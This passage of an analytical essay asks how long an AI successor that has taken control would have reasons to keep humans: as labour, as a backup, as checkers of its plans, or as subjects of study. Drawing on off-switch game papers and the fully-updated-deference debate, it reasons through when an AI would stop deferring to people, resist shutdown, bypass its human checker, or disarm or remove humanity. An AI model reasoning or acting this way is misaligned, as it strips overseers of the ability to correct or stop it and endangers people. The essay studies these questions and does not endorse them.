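where $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, $W$ is land and $A$ is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which here is $aY/L$. If AI can replace human workers, then building AIs amounts to adding labour. Suppose that labour and capital both grow by a factor $g$ while land and technology stay as they are. Output then grows by $g^{1-c}$ and the wage changes by a factor of $g^{-c}$. With $c = 0.2$, a hundredfold expansion would cut the wage by about 60 per cent.

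Better technology raises $A$ and can more than offset this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett thinks this may continue for many years after AI becomes widespread. It can't continue forever, because even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, wages fall to the cost of sustaining the cheapest worker. In the past that worker was a human who needed food. If AIs need less energy for the same work, wages can settle below the cost of a person's food. Barnett puts the chance of this at about one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred.

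His forecast is about wages, and he notes that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. A successor would have to choose to provide these. To the successor, the wage measures the value of one more person's work. When that value falls below the value of the resources needed to support the person, the successor no longer has a reason to preserve people for their labour.

### The fate of working horses

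Britain lost more than a third of its working horses between 1901 and 1924, or about 2 per cent a year. Their numbers had peaked long after railways took over long-distance haulage. For decades railways made horses more useful, because goods still had to get to and from the stations. The decline came when motor vehicles could do the remaining work. Human labour might follow the same pattern, staying valuable while robots do 95 per cent of the work and losing its value quickly once they can do the rest.

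Smith doubts that the cost of feed led people to give up horses, since calories were getting cheaper. He blames a shortage of urban land for stables and of human time to look after the animals. A successor would face a similar problem in managing people who work too slowly to justify the attention.

The comparison fails in other ways, not all of which favour humanity. Owners controlled how many horses were bred, and they bred fewer once horses cost more to keep than they earned. People have children without a successor's permission, so its having no use for them would not by itself reduce their number. To do that, it would have to take the land and energy they lived on. People can also learn new jobs, which horses could do only within narrow limits.

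On the other hand, people, not cars, decided what happened to horses, and some people liked horses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, though far fewer than before the car. Those horses survive because people place something like final value on them, which a successor might not place on humans. Unlike horses, people might also build a rival to their successor.

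### People as a backup

People could be useful to a successor with a fully automated industry if that industry failed completely. Vernor Vinge called humans a backup because he thought that if all the machines went away, it would be in human nature to build back up to superhuman AI.

A successor could rely on backup machines instead of people. Suppose it keeps copies of itself and its factories at five sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any century. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all five in the same century is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion, so the successor would have little need for people as an additional backup.

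But copies of the same system are unlikely to fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is a single fault that disables all of them at once because they share it, such as an error in their software or a flaw in a chip that every site uses. Let $p$ be the chance that any one site fails in a century, $n$ the number of sites, and $\beta$ the share of failures with a common cause. The chance of losing everything is then approximately

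$$\beta p + \big[(1-\beta)p\big]^n.$$

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, this comes to about one in a thousand per century, ten million times higher than before. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, which does not depend on $n$, so fifty sites would be no safer than five. The successor needs a reserve that does not share the fault, and people don't run on its chips or its software. (They might also notice the fault before it did any damage, but that is a separate reason for keeping them.)

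### Whether people would survive the failure

A fault in the successor's software, or a geomagnetic storm that wrecked power grids, could stop the machines without directly harming people. But if the machines had been growing the food and pumping the water, most people might die within weeks. A large asteroid or a nuclear war could destroy both the machines and their human backup.

To be much use as a backup, people would have to live without depending on the successor, with their own farms and tools, and know how to make things. If restarting the chip factories could take decades with eight billion people and all the textbooks, a few thousand farmers whose families had not worked in industry for generations might need centuries. That delay is compatible with Vinge's argument, which requires only that people eventually succeed.

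It is less clear that the successor would benefit if people rebuilt AI. People who started again from nothing would build some AI, but it would probably not have the same goals as the one they had lost. A successor that cared about its own goals would have to leave copies of itself behind and hope that the survivors chose to run them. They would have good reason not to, having already lost control of the world to it once. Vinge's suggestion works best for a successor that wants some kind of machine intelligence to exist and doesn't much mind whose goals it serves.

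### Dormant machines of another design

A successor could instead store machines that share as little as possible with the ones in use. They might have older, coarser chips and separately written software, and be kept switched off deep underground. They would need no food and would have the successor's goals.

Suppose that such a reserve of dormant machines would work in 99 out of 100 common-cause failures. The chance of permanent loss would then fall from one in a thousand to one in 100,000 per century. Suppose also, generously, that people would restore the successor half the time if everything else had failed. On average, they would save it about once in 200,000 years without the reserve and about once in 20 million years with it. The reserve would therefore make this reason to keep people a hundred times weaker, though it would not remove it.

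People do have some advantages over machines in a vault. As Lee says, the body repairs itself in ways that nobody knows how to manufacture. People also reproduce, so a community could stay ready for thousands of years without spare parts, while stored machines would slowly decay unless something maintained them. And the successor, which did not design humans, would have designed both its working machines and its stored ones, perhaps with the same mistake in each.

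For that reason, the successor might struggle to be sure of the 99 per cent. It could test the reserve against every failure it had thought of, but not against the dangerous ones, which it would not have foreseen. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that common-cause failures happen less than once in a thousand centuries, it would need about 3,000 centuries without one. Colonies around other stars would protect it from an asteroid but not from an error it had copied to all of them.

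The need for a backup could therefore last much longer than the need for labour, which may end within decades of a takeover. But the benefit to the successor would be small, and keeping people able to provide it would be risky, because a community that could feed itself, run an industry and build AI without the successor's help could also build a competitor. The successor could reduce this danger by keeping the community small or denying it advanced tools, but people would then take longer to rebuild anything and be less likely to succeed.

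## How long would a human check on the successor's errors be worth having?

People might also prevent a successor's mistakes by reviewing its plans and objecting to the bad ones before it acted. This would give the successor a reason to keep people only if they caught enough bad plans to make up for the good ones they delayed. As the successor improved, it would produce fewer bad plans for them to catch.

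### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot's choice between acting and asking. The robot has a plan whose value to a person may be positive or negative. The person knows the value, but the robot doesn't. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

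If the person always decides correctly, the robot cannot lose by waiting for her decision. She lets a good plan through and stops a bad one, so the robot gets 0 instead of doing harm. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way, even if it is 99.9 per cent confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the rule that free information never has a negative value, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good.

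The robot in this game wants whatever the person wants, and she is the authority on that. A successor might want something else. People would then have no special knowledge of its goals, and could help only by noticing that a plan would fail to achieve those goals, perhaps because it relied on a false assumption. They also might not want to help. If a plan served the successor but harmed people, they would have good reason to call it a mistake.

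### What a fallible checker is worth

Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, even though the car may have a fault.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when asking pays if the person sometimes gets it wrong. In a simple case of their model, a good plan is worth $+1$ and a bad one $-1$. Let $p$ be the chance that the plan is good, which we can take to be more than a half, and let $e$ be the chance that the checker misjudges it. Then

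$$\text{asking} = p(1-e) - (1-p)e = p - e, \qquad \text{acting} = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

The value of asking is the good plans the checker approves minus the bad ones she misses. This exceeds the value of acting without asking by $1 - p - e$, so the check is worth having only while $e < 1 - p$, meaning the checker is wrong less often than the successor.

| Chance that the plan is bad | Checker's error rate | Value of asking | Value of acting |
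|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The checker is equally accurate in every row, but by the last row she stops more good plans than bad ones. In practice her error rate would probably rise as the plans became harder to understand, and at 50 per cent her judgments would be no better than chance.

A successor could treat an objection as evidence and decide for itself instead of obeying, but with a single checker this leads to the same condition. By Bayes' rule, her objection makes the plan more likely to be bad than good only if $(1-p)(1-e) > pe$, which simplifies to $e < 1-p$. If $e$ is greater than $1-p$, the successor would go ahead whatever she said, so it would have no reason to ask.

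The error rate has to include hostility as well as honest mistakes. Wängberg and colleagues prove that a person who chooses wrongly a fifth of the time is equivalent in their model to a rational person with a one-in-five chance of wanting the opposite outcome. People who had lost control of the world to a successor might have a high error rate, in this sense, on the plans that affected them most.

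The condition is much less strict when mistakes are very expensive. If a bad plan loses $L$ rather than 1, asking pays as long as

$$1 - p > \frac{e}{e + (1-e)L}.$$

Suppose that a bad plan does 1,000 times as much damage as a good plan does good, and that the human checker is wrong one time in five. She is worth consulting until the successor's own error rate falls to about 1 in 4,000. A successor might therefore stop asking people about routine decisions quite early but keep asking them about a few dangerous ones.

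The original game also assumes that asking takes no time or resources. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines this assumption and two others, that the human is rational and that the game happens only once. (CIRL is the wider framework behind the game, in which an AI learns a person's goal while pursuing it.) Small changes to these assumptions can produce an AI that resists correction. A successor would have to support its human checkers and wait while they thought, perhaps thousands of times more slowly than it did. Even a perfect checker would save only $(1-p)L$ per plan on average. If the successor made one mistake in a million plans and each mistake lost it 1,000, the checker would be worth 0.001 per plan, and the successor would stop asking once the delay and upkeep came to more than that.

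### Seeing something the successor cannot

A checker can be more useful than her general ability suggests if she knows something the successor doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the off-switch game so that the human and the AI each see only part of the situation.

In one of their examples, an AI has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 but fails without doing damage on version 2.0, for a loss of 1. New code is worth 5 on version 2.0 but crashes version 1.0, for a loss of 5.

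If the AI always asks before running code, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better if the AI runs old code without asking and consults her only about new code, which is worth 1.75. The AI should therefore bypass her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational, knows something important, and has the same goals as the AI.

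Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI observes everything the human observes, it never needs to ask. A successor could reach that point well before it stopped making mistakes. A rational person who saw no more than it did would still have no grounds for overruling it. But the result assumes that both reason perfectly from what they observe. A person might notice an error in the successor's reasoning even if she had no information that it lacked.

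Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or the AI less, makes the AI ask the human less often. So people could not be sure that keeping secrets from a successor would prolong their usefulness.

### How much a crowd can add

A successor that distrusted one person's judgment might still listen to many people. Suppose each person misjudges 20 per cent of both good and bad plans. They are then four times as likely to object to a bad plan as to a good one, so each independent objection multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by four. If the successor initially put the chance that a plan was bad at one in a billion, fifteen such objections would multiply the odds by $4^{15}$, or about 1.07 billion, and the successor should then consider the plan slightly more likely to be bad than good.

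But people's mistakes are not independent. They have similar brains and read many of the same books. Suppose that there is a 1 per cent chance that the plan exploits a misconception they share, in which case each of them gets it wrong 80 per cent of the time. If $n$ people all object, they multiply the odds by

$$\frac{0.99 \times 4^n + 0.01}{0.01 \times 4^n + 0.99},$$

which can never exceed 99.

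| People who all object | Increase in the odds if mistakes are independent | Increase with a 1% chance of a shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 3.9 times |
| 3 | 64 times | 39 times |
| 5 | 1,024 times | 90 times |
| 10 | 1 million times | 99 times |
| 15 | 1.07 billion times | 99 times |

If wrongly heeding an objection would be as bad as wrongly ignoring one, no number of human objectors should change the successor's mind once its own chance of error falls below 1 per cent. Adding more checkers does not protect against a misconception they all share, just as adding backup sites does not protect against a failure that would disable them all.

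The table also suggests that this reason would protect very few people, because ten objectors would be almost as persuasive as eight billion. The successor might still need a larger community to train them, and different experts for different plans.

Even if the fifteen people judged independently, a very reliable successor would seldom benefit from consulting them. If one plan in a billion is bad, all fifteen would object to only about one plan in 15 billion, and nearly half of those plans would be good. Keeping the panel through so many decisions to catch a single bad plan would be worthwhile only if that plan could destroy the successor.

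### Learning from people, then overruling them

People would also teach a successor something whenever they checked a plan. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this effect by simulating a robot that tries to infer what a person wants from her orders. The robot had ten possible actions at each step, and the person sometimes ordered the wrong one. As the robot learned, it obeyed less and less, until it followed her orders only when they were right.

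Milli and colleagues found that the more error-prone people were, the more a robot could gain in the long run by disobeying them. But the robot also took longer to reach that gain, because their orders were noisier evidence of what they wanted. The robot obeyed less than it should have if its model left out something the person cared about, because it mistook some sensible orders for errors.

The problem of *fully updated deference* is a more general version of this. Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, first raised it as an objection to a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper on the off-switch game. Russell hopes that an AI will accept correction if it is unsure what people want and expects them to know better.

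Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an AI that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue was wrong and considers the other two theories equally likely.

Suppose the right product is worth 100 to the AI and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the AI guesses, or splits its output evenly between the two, it expects to get 50. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will go on to pursue what they really want. The AI should accept being switched off if it expects the result to be worth more than 50 by its own standards.

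But the AI can do better by staying on, finding out whether people want paperclips or staples, and then making the right one itself. That is worth nearly 100. People had an advantage only because they knew something the AI didn't, so once the AI learns it, it has no further reason to defer to them.

Giving the AI a question it could never settle would not preserve its deference. If nothing could reduce its uncertainty, the AI would average over the possibilities and act on the result. Suppose it ended up 70 per cent sure that it should make red paperclips and 30 per cent sure that it should make yellow staples, with no way to learn more. Paperclips would be worth 70 to it and staples 30, so it would make paperclips, just as it would if it were certain of them. Learning the truth would be worth another 30, but by assumption people couldn't tell the AI the answer. If they could, it would ask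 them, and the question could be settled.

The AI also doesn't have to become certain before it stops deferring. In an exchange with Russell that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, Yudkowsky points out that it will stop once further evidence isn't worth the effort. A successor searching for uses for humans will stop searching for the same reason.

Russell replied that an uncertain AI would act cautiously and keep asking permission before doing anything that might cause harm. In his view, the objection works only if the AI has ruled out the truth from the start, for example by giving zero probability to every theory in which people don't want the universe filled with stationery. He added that if its final idea of human values were only 0.1 per cent off, people would probably still be far better off than if they had pursued their values unaided. Yudkowsky thinks that any learning rule anyone now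 knows how to write would settle on values far from human ones.

A defender of Russell's approach has made a related objection. If the truth is among the AI's theories and it reasons well, then an AI that refuses to be switched off after learning all it can is probably right that switching it off would be worse for people. If it is wrong, the fault lies in its starting theories or the way it weighs evidence, not in its lack of deference. But designers wanted the off switch in case they had made exactly that kind of mistake. Uncertainty cannot give them a working off switch once the AI has learned all it can, so they still need a learning procedure that reaches the right conclusions.

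The objection may well be correct about where the fault lies. But both sides accept that the AI will eventually stop deferring to people, and humanity's fate then depends on whether it has learned to care about them. If it has, it will preserve them for their own sake, but otherwise their advice is no longer a reason to keep them.

### Would the successor act early?

An AI that can foresee that it will stop deferring to humans may resist being switched off even now, because it expects to do better later if it is still running. In that case, its uncertainty would not make it correctable, even while it still has a lot to learn.

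While a successor still has to learn from living people, it has a reason not to remove them today, even if it will have no use for them tomorrow. Killing them would end its learning, just as switching it off would. In the example, an AI that killed everyone before asking about paperclips and staples would expect 50. One that asked first would expect 100, minus whatever it lost by keeping people alive until they answered. It should wait if that loss is below 50, even if it is certain that it will kill them afterwards.

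The same goes for a successor that uses people to check its plans. Suppose that 10 per cent of its plans are bad this year, that it expects only 1 per cent to be bad next year, and that its human checkers are wrong 5 per cent of the time. The check gains the successor 0.05 per plan this year but would lose it 0.04 per plan next year. The successor can't identify this year's bad plans just by knowing that it will improve, so it should keep the check for now.

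Foresight could still shorten the time a successor preserves humanity if people were dangerous in the meantime. Suppose the check will help with ten more plans, for a total gain of 0.5, but there is a 1 per cent chance that people will use the time to regain control, in which case the successor would lose 100. The expected loss of 1 exceeds the gain, so the successor would do better to give up the check immediately. It could also take away people's power to interfere and keep them as advisers, which would preserve the gain without most of the risk. The anticipation argument therefore gives a successor a better reason to disarm people than to kill them.

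It carries over more fully if the successor can learn what it needs from records, or from a few people it keeps for that purpose. It also carries over if nothing people could say would change the successor's plans. In either case, removing the rest of humanity would not interrupt any useful learning.

### When human input stops helping today

Experiments with current AI give some idea of when human input stops being useful. *If Anyone Builds It* gives chess and medical examples without figures, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites figures for medicine from a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it 74 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a 2023 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that people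 tend to discount an AI's advice when it is right, which may explain why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found something similar across other tasks in a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare tests with different scoring. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

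*AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team's automated and continually updated successor to that work, has far more data. Across 1,955 results, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Across the 171 results that also included a score for the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better partner by 0.35. The margin of error for that shortfall, 0.18 to 0.52, includes the earlier figure, so human involvement has not clearly become more harmful as AI has improved, though it has not become helpful either.

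Results vary widely around the averages, and the most relevant difference is which partner is stronger. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone, as the error-rate condition would suggest. A successor would be the stronger partner in most tasks from the start.

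In a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, described in *Confirmation bias*, people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, even when the examples were unlike those the AI had learned from. This is evidence against the most natural reason for keeping a human check, which is that people could still help in unfamiliar situations, where an AI's training is a poor guide. But it is only one study, of a much weaker AI than a successor would be.

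Other findings are more favourable to people. Combining people with AI reduced performance on decision-making tasks but improved it on content creation. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no clear overall effect. Many studies in this field are small.

People had a say in the answer in these experiments, and many of the losses may have come from giving them too much say. A successor could ignore its human advisers whenever their record showed that they were likely to be wrong. Leaving aside delay and upkeep, they would then be useless at worst. The successor might keep a few who rarely objected but were usually right when they did.

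A successor would most need a human check for mistakes that neither it nor its tests could recognise. Diagnostic experiments like these provide little evidence of how well people would catch such mistakes, because the experimenters have to know the correct diagnoses to score the answers.

### Critics that the successor could build

Yudkowsky and Soares offer no test of their claim that a successor could design advisers more varied than people are. Whether those advisers could replace people as critics depends on how often they would miss the same faults the successor misses.

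Suppose that 1 per cent of the successor's plans are bad and that an AI critic approves every good one. Nine-tenths of the bad plans result from ordinary slips, and the critic catches 99 per cent of these. The rest come from a flaw that the successor has unknowingly copied into every critic, so no critic catches them. The critic therefore misses about 11 per cent of the bad plans, and about 0.11 per cent of the plans it approves are bad. More critics of the same kind could reduce the second figure to 0.10 per cent but no further.

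Suppose a human panel is added that misjudges 1 per cent of plans, good and bad alike. If a bad plan loses only as much as a good one gains, the panel does more harm than good, because it rejects 1 per cent of good plans when only 0.11 per cent of approved plans are bad. AI critics can therefore make people redundant even while sharing a flaw with the successor. If a bad plan loses 1,000 times as much as a good one gains, however, the panel is worth having until only about 1 in 100,000 approved plans is bad. To reach that level, the successor would have to catch practically all its ordinary slips and cut the shared flaw from a tenth of its bad plans to about a thousandth.

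It might manage this by building critics in very different ways, for example by training them on different data or letting some evolve without its guidance. But it would have difficulty knowing when it had succeeded, because, as with its reserve machines, it could test the critics only against faults it had thought of.

The example generously assumes that people would be free of the shared flaw. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may go wrong together because both draw on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. If a successor had picked up a false belief from human books, the people checking its plans might well approve one based on that belief. People would be most useful for catching flaws that arose after the successor had stopped learning from humans, but by then its plans might be too complicated for people to follow.

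A successor made up of many AIs might have a different use for people, as referees. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) analyses two AIs that can each either act or hand the decision to a human. When each AI's best move depended on what the other did, the AIs sometimes handed over decisions even when they were sure which game they were playing. In some cases, an AI's preference for human supervision grew stronger as the human became less rational.

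Dable-Heath and colleagues call this result counterintuitive. It may arise because predictable moves are a disadvantage in games like rock-paper-scissors, and an erratic human makes an AI harder to predict. If so, a random number generator would work just as well. Rival AIs that wanted an impartial judge would have a better reason to keep people, at least until they could agree on a machine they all trusted.

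## When would there be nothing left worth learning from living humans?

A successor that no longer asked people for advice might still want to study them. People hold a *stock* of information in their genomes, brains, languages and history, and they produce a *flow* of new information as they continue to think, make and do things.

A successor could exhaust the stock of existing information in living humans by recording everything it has a use for. The flow of new information people keep producing need not run out, but it is a reason to keep them only while it is worth more than whatever else their land and energy could produce.

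The stock of information is large, but storing it looks feasible. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, estimated the storage needed to record everything a person ever sees, hears and feels. A lifetime of $3 \times 10^9$ seconds at $10^5$ bits a second, about the rate of a film of reasonable quality, comes to 37.5 terabytes, which would fit on two large hard drives. Eight billion such records would need 300 billion terabytes, a daunting amount today but perhaps not for an AI that could turn planets into computers. Getting the information out of people would be harder, because much of it, like the tacit knowledge of chip engineers, exists only in their heads.

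### Why an endless supply might not be enough

One respondent to Sotala's 2012 request thought that humans would be worth studying for a very long time. The respondent argued that many kinds of superintelligence, even one that cared only about gold atoms, would want to know what aliens might be like, and would keep humans to study because their own origins would be a good clue. The respondent did not claim this for every superintelligence, or even for 99 per cent of those that people were likely to build.

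A sceptic thought that one generation of humans would supply more than enough data. The respondent estimated that it would take "billions of years" to run out of things to learn from humans, because they were such a deep clue.

Another critic answered that even if humans were an inexhaustible subject, studying them would have to be the best use of resources the AI could think of. It could instead study other AIs, which would exist anyway and could vary far more than people do. It could also design new life forms to test its theories, or raise a few humans and run many experiments on them, whereas human history has happened only once.

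A simple example supports the critic. Suppose the first year of studying humans is worth 1,000 to the successor, the second 500, and year $n$ is worth $1{,}000/n$. Used elsewhere, the same resources would yield 1 a year. The total value of studying humans has no upper limit, so in that sense humans are inexhaustible. In the first thousand years the successor learns things worth about 7,500, and in the rest of the first billion years it would learn things worth another 13,800. But over that remaining time the resources would yield almost a billion elsewhere, so it should stop studying humans after a thousand years. At this rate of decline, study would stay worthwhile for a billion years only if the resources yielded no more elsewhere each year than a billionth of what the first year of study was worth.

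The respondent also argued that human history is irreplaceable and that early wars might destroy it before anyone had properly backed it up. That is a good reason for a successor to copy the records quickly, after which it would need living people only for what the records left out.

### Could a model replace people?

An online essay, *AI Needs Us?*, argues that records and models will always leave something out, so an AI's model of humanity would be incomplete however detailed it was. The essay supports this with two ideas from computer science.

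The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can print a million zeros, but a random string has no description shorter than itself. The essay suggests that a description of a human life may be nearly as hard to shorten. Some processes are also *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to go through every step. Small influences can also make prediction extremely difficult. By the ninth collision on a billiard table, a forecast has to account for the gravity of a person standing beside the table.

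Complexity limits how much a successor could compress its records of humanity, but it doesn't prevent the successor from making them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that a program that returns a stored string is only negligibly longer than the string. Even a completely incompressible record of a person's life would still fit on the two hard drives.

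Irreducibility is a better argument, because it concerns the new information living people keep producing. If it holds for human societies, a successor that removed people would never learn exactly what they would have done next. But it might not want to know. One reader of the essay pointed out that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to keep computing them, so by the same reasoning an AI would build ever larger computers to find more digits, and could use people's atoms to do it.

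The essay's author replied that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things, and that humans are more complex than pi. This is true in Kolmogorov's sense, since a short program can print pi forever, but random noise is even more complex by that measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) lists this among the ways a curious AI could go wrong, because an AI whose curiosity depended on such a definition of complexity might eventually replace humans with noise.

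Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity avoids that problem. He measures how interesting some data $D$ is by how fast an observer is learning to compress it:

$$I(D, O(t)) \sim \frac{\partial B(D, O(t))}{\partial t},$$

where $B$ is how compressible the data seems to the observer in its current state, $O(t)$. A dark room is boring because there is nothing more to learn about it. A screen of white noise is boring because the observer never gets any better at predicting it. People would interest a successor for as long as it was still finding new patterns in them.

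If that is right, the essay's argument has a serious problem. People are interesting because of the patterns in their behaviour, and a model can learn those patterns. Once the successor has learned every pattern it can, whatever remains is, by this standard, no more interesting than the white noise.

The essay also warns that a coarse model could miss rare events, such as a small invention or a cultural shift that upsets the successor's forecasts. Such errors matter while the successor shares a planet with people, but it would not need to forecast people who were gone. A human invention might be valuable in its own right, but it would justify keeping people only if the successor would not soon have invented it.

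### The hope that a curious AI would keep people

Elon Musk has based a plan for AI safety on curiosity. When he launched his company xAI in 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He expanded on this in February 2026, arguing to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a few more robots or solar cells and would never see how humanity might have developed.

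Patel asked why the AI wouldn't be more interested in whatever it could turn people into. Musk replied that variety matters as well as numbers, and that more copies of the same robot would add little. But a successor could make different kinds of robots. Patel imagined it making a million varieties and keeping humans as well, which would make humans one source of variety among a great many.

Musk was still making the argument in October 2026. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, he expects superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance. A reserve can keep a species going without holding many animals. Patel had already observed that humans are trying to understand the universe without expanding the chimpanzees' range.

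Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity for decades, expects AIs to become less interested in people. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he says their interest will last "as long as they don't understand life and civilisation", and that they will then be much more interested in one another. He says the same in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, but he is not worried, because he thinks AIs will move out into space, where there is far more sunlight, and people will then have "some sort of protection through lack of interest". That protection depends on the successor having little use for the Earth, not on anything people could teach it.

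Herrmann and Schmidhuber's work suggests how a successor's interest in humanity might fade. They treat learning as a search for ever shorter programs that reproduce the same data. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially as the gap since the last one grows, and experiments with three simple kinds of computer program supported this. A successor that had gone a long time without learning anything important from its records of humanity would therefore have little reason to expect more from them. But the data in their model is fixed, so the result applies better to existing records than to living people, who could still do something new that was worth learning about.

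Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a successor would feel curious. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the online supplement to their book, they accept that any capable mind has to investigate things before it knows what use they will be. Humans do this partly because they enjoy finding things out. An AI could instead estimate the value of information. For example, it might notice that odd noises often matter and make a policy of checking them, without enjoying it. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, they add that an AI without such habits would probably acquire them on its way to superintelligence.

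Yudkowsky and Soares admit that an AI might come to value some kinds of exploration for their own sake. They think a superintelligence would more likely calculate whether exploring was worthwhile, because that is more efficient, and that even one with a curiosity drive might replace that drive with calculation. Such a successor would keep studying people only while doing so was worthwhile, as in the earlier stopping example.

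An AI successor's interest in studying people might end suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then switch all at once to making the best one it had found when further improvements became negligible. If a successor likewise studied people intensively right up until it stopped, they could not take its continued interest as a sign that they were safe.

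An AI that valued curiosity for its own sake might be no safer, because valuing discovery is different from valuing people. In Schmidhuber's theory, a curious agent can get bored with a subject when something else would be easier to learn about, which is close to the critic's point in the 2012 discussion. Yudkowsky and Soares apply their better-means argument to fascination in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, arguing that an AI could use people's matter and energy to build minds that interested it more. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Such an AI might empty the solar system so that it could be completely confident of knowing every fact about it.

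### How many people would a study need?

Astral Codex Ten suggests that a curious AI might learn the basic principles from a few thousand people and simulate the rest. Opinion polls work similarly, since a small random sample can reveal a lot about a very large population.

Suppose that a successor wants to know what proportion of people would return a lost wallet. To be 95 per cent confident of getting within a margin $m$ of the right answer, it needs a random sample of about

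$$n = 0.25\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2$$

people. The 0.25 allows for the hardest case, in which half of them would return it. To get within 0.1 percentage points, $m$ is 0.001 and the successor needs 960,400 people. The size of the whole population hardly matters until the sample becomes a large part of it. The table allows for a population of eight billion.

| Margin of error | People needed | Share of humanity |
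|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 97 | 1 in 82 million |
| 1 percentage point | 9,604 | 1 in 830,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 960,000 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 95 million | 1.2% |
| 0.001 percentage points | 4.4 billion | 55% |

Each extra decimal place of precision requires a sample about a hundred times as large, until the sample approaches the whole population. A successor would need billions of people only if it cared about the third decimal place of a percentage, and it is hard to see why it would. Its need for information could therefore give it a reason to preserve a million people long after it had stopped being a reason to preserve the other 99.99 per cent.

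Finding rare traits takes larger samples. If one person in a billion has a certain gene, only about eight people alive have it, and a random sample would need roughly 2.5 billion people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But the successor could test everybody once and then keep the eight, with no need to keep the billions who had tested negative.

Sampling works less well for whole societies. A million people could form a thousand villages but only one large city. To estimate the share of civilisations that collapse to within 0.1 percentage points, the successor would need to observe nearly a million of them. That could be a reason to let people multiply and settle other planets, though simulating the civilisations might be easier.

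A sample is also a poor substitute for the whole population when each person might contribute something original. Eight billion people will have more new ideas than a million, so a successor that wanted as many new ideas as possible would have a reason to keep everyone. This is probably the best information-based argument for preserving all of humanity. It holds only while human ideas are worth more to the successor than the ideas it could get by giving the same resources to AIs.

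### What scans and simulations would have to reproduce

A scan detailed enough to preserve what a person knows would add the contents of their brain to the stock of recorded knowledge. A simulation could also produce new knowledge, because the simulated person would keep thinking. Either could end the successor's need for living people much sooner.

To scan a brain, the successor would have to record at least which brain cells connect to which, and how strongly. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that a brain has about a million billion connections. At 6 bits each, the figure he used in his 2008 estimate, one brain would take up 750 terabytes, and a million brains would take up 750 million terabytes. Nobody has recorded a whole human brain in that detail, and connection strengths alone might not be enough.

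A simulation would also have to reproduce how the connections change as the person learns, how hormones and the rest of the body affect the brain, and how people influence one another. How much of this detail it needed would depend on the question being studied. Astral Codex Ten compares the crudest version to the computer game SimCity, whose citizens are little more than a set of preferences about traffic. A simulation that crude might be enough for planning roads, but it wouldn't show how people invent things.

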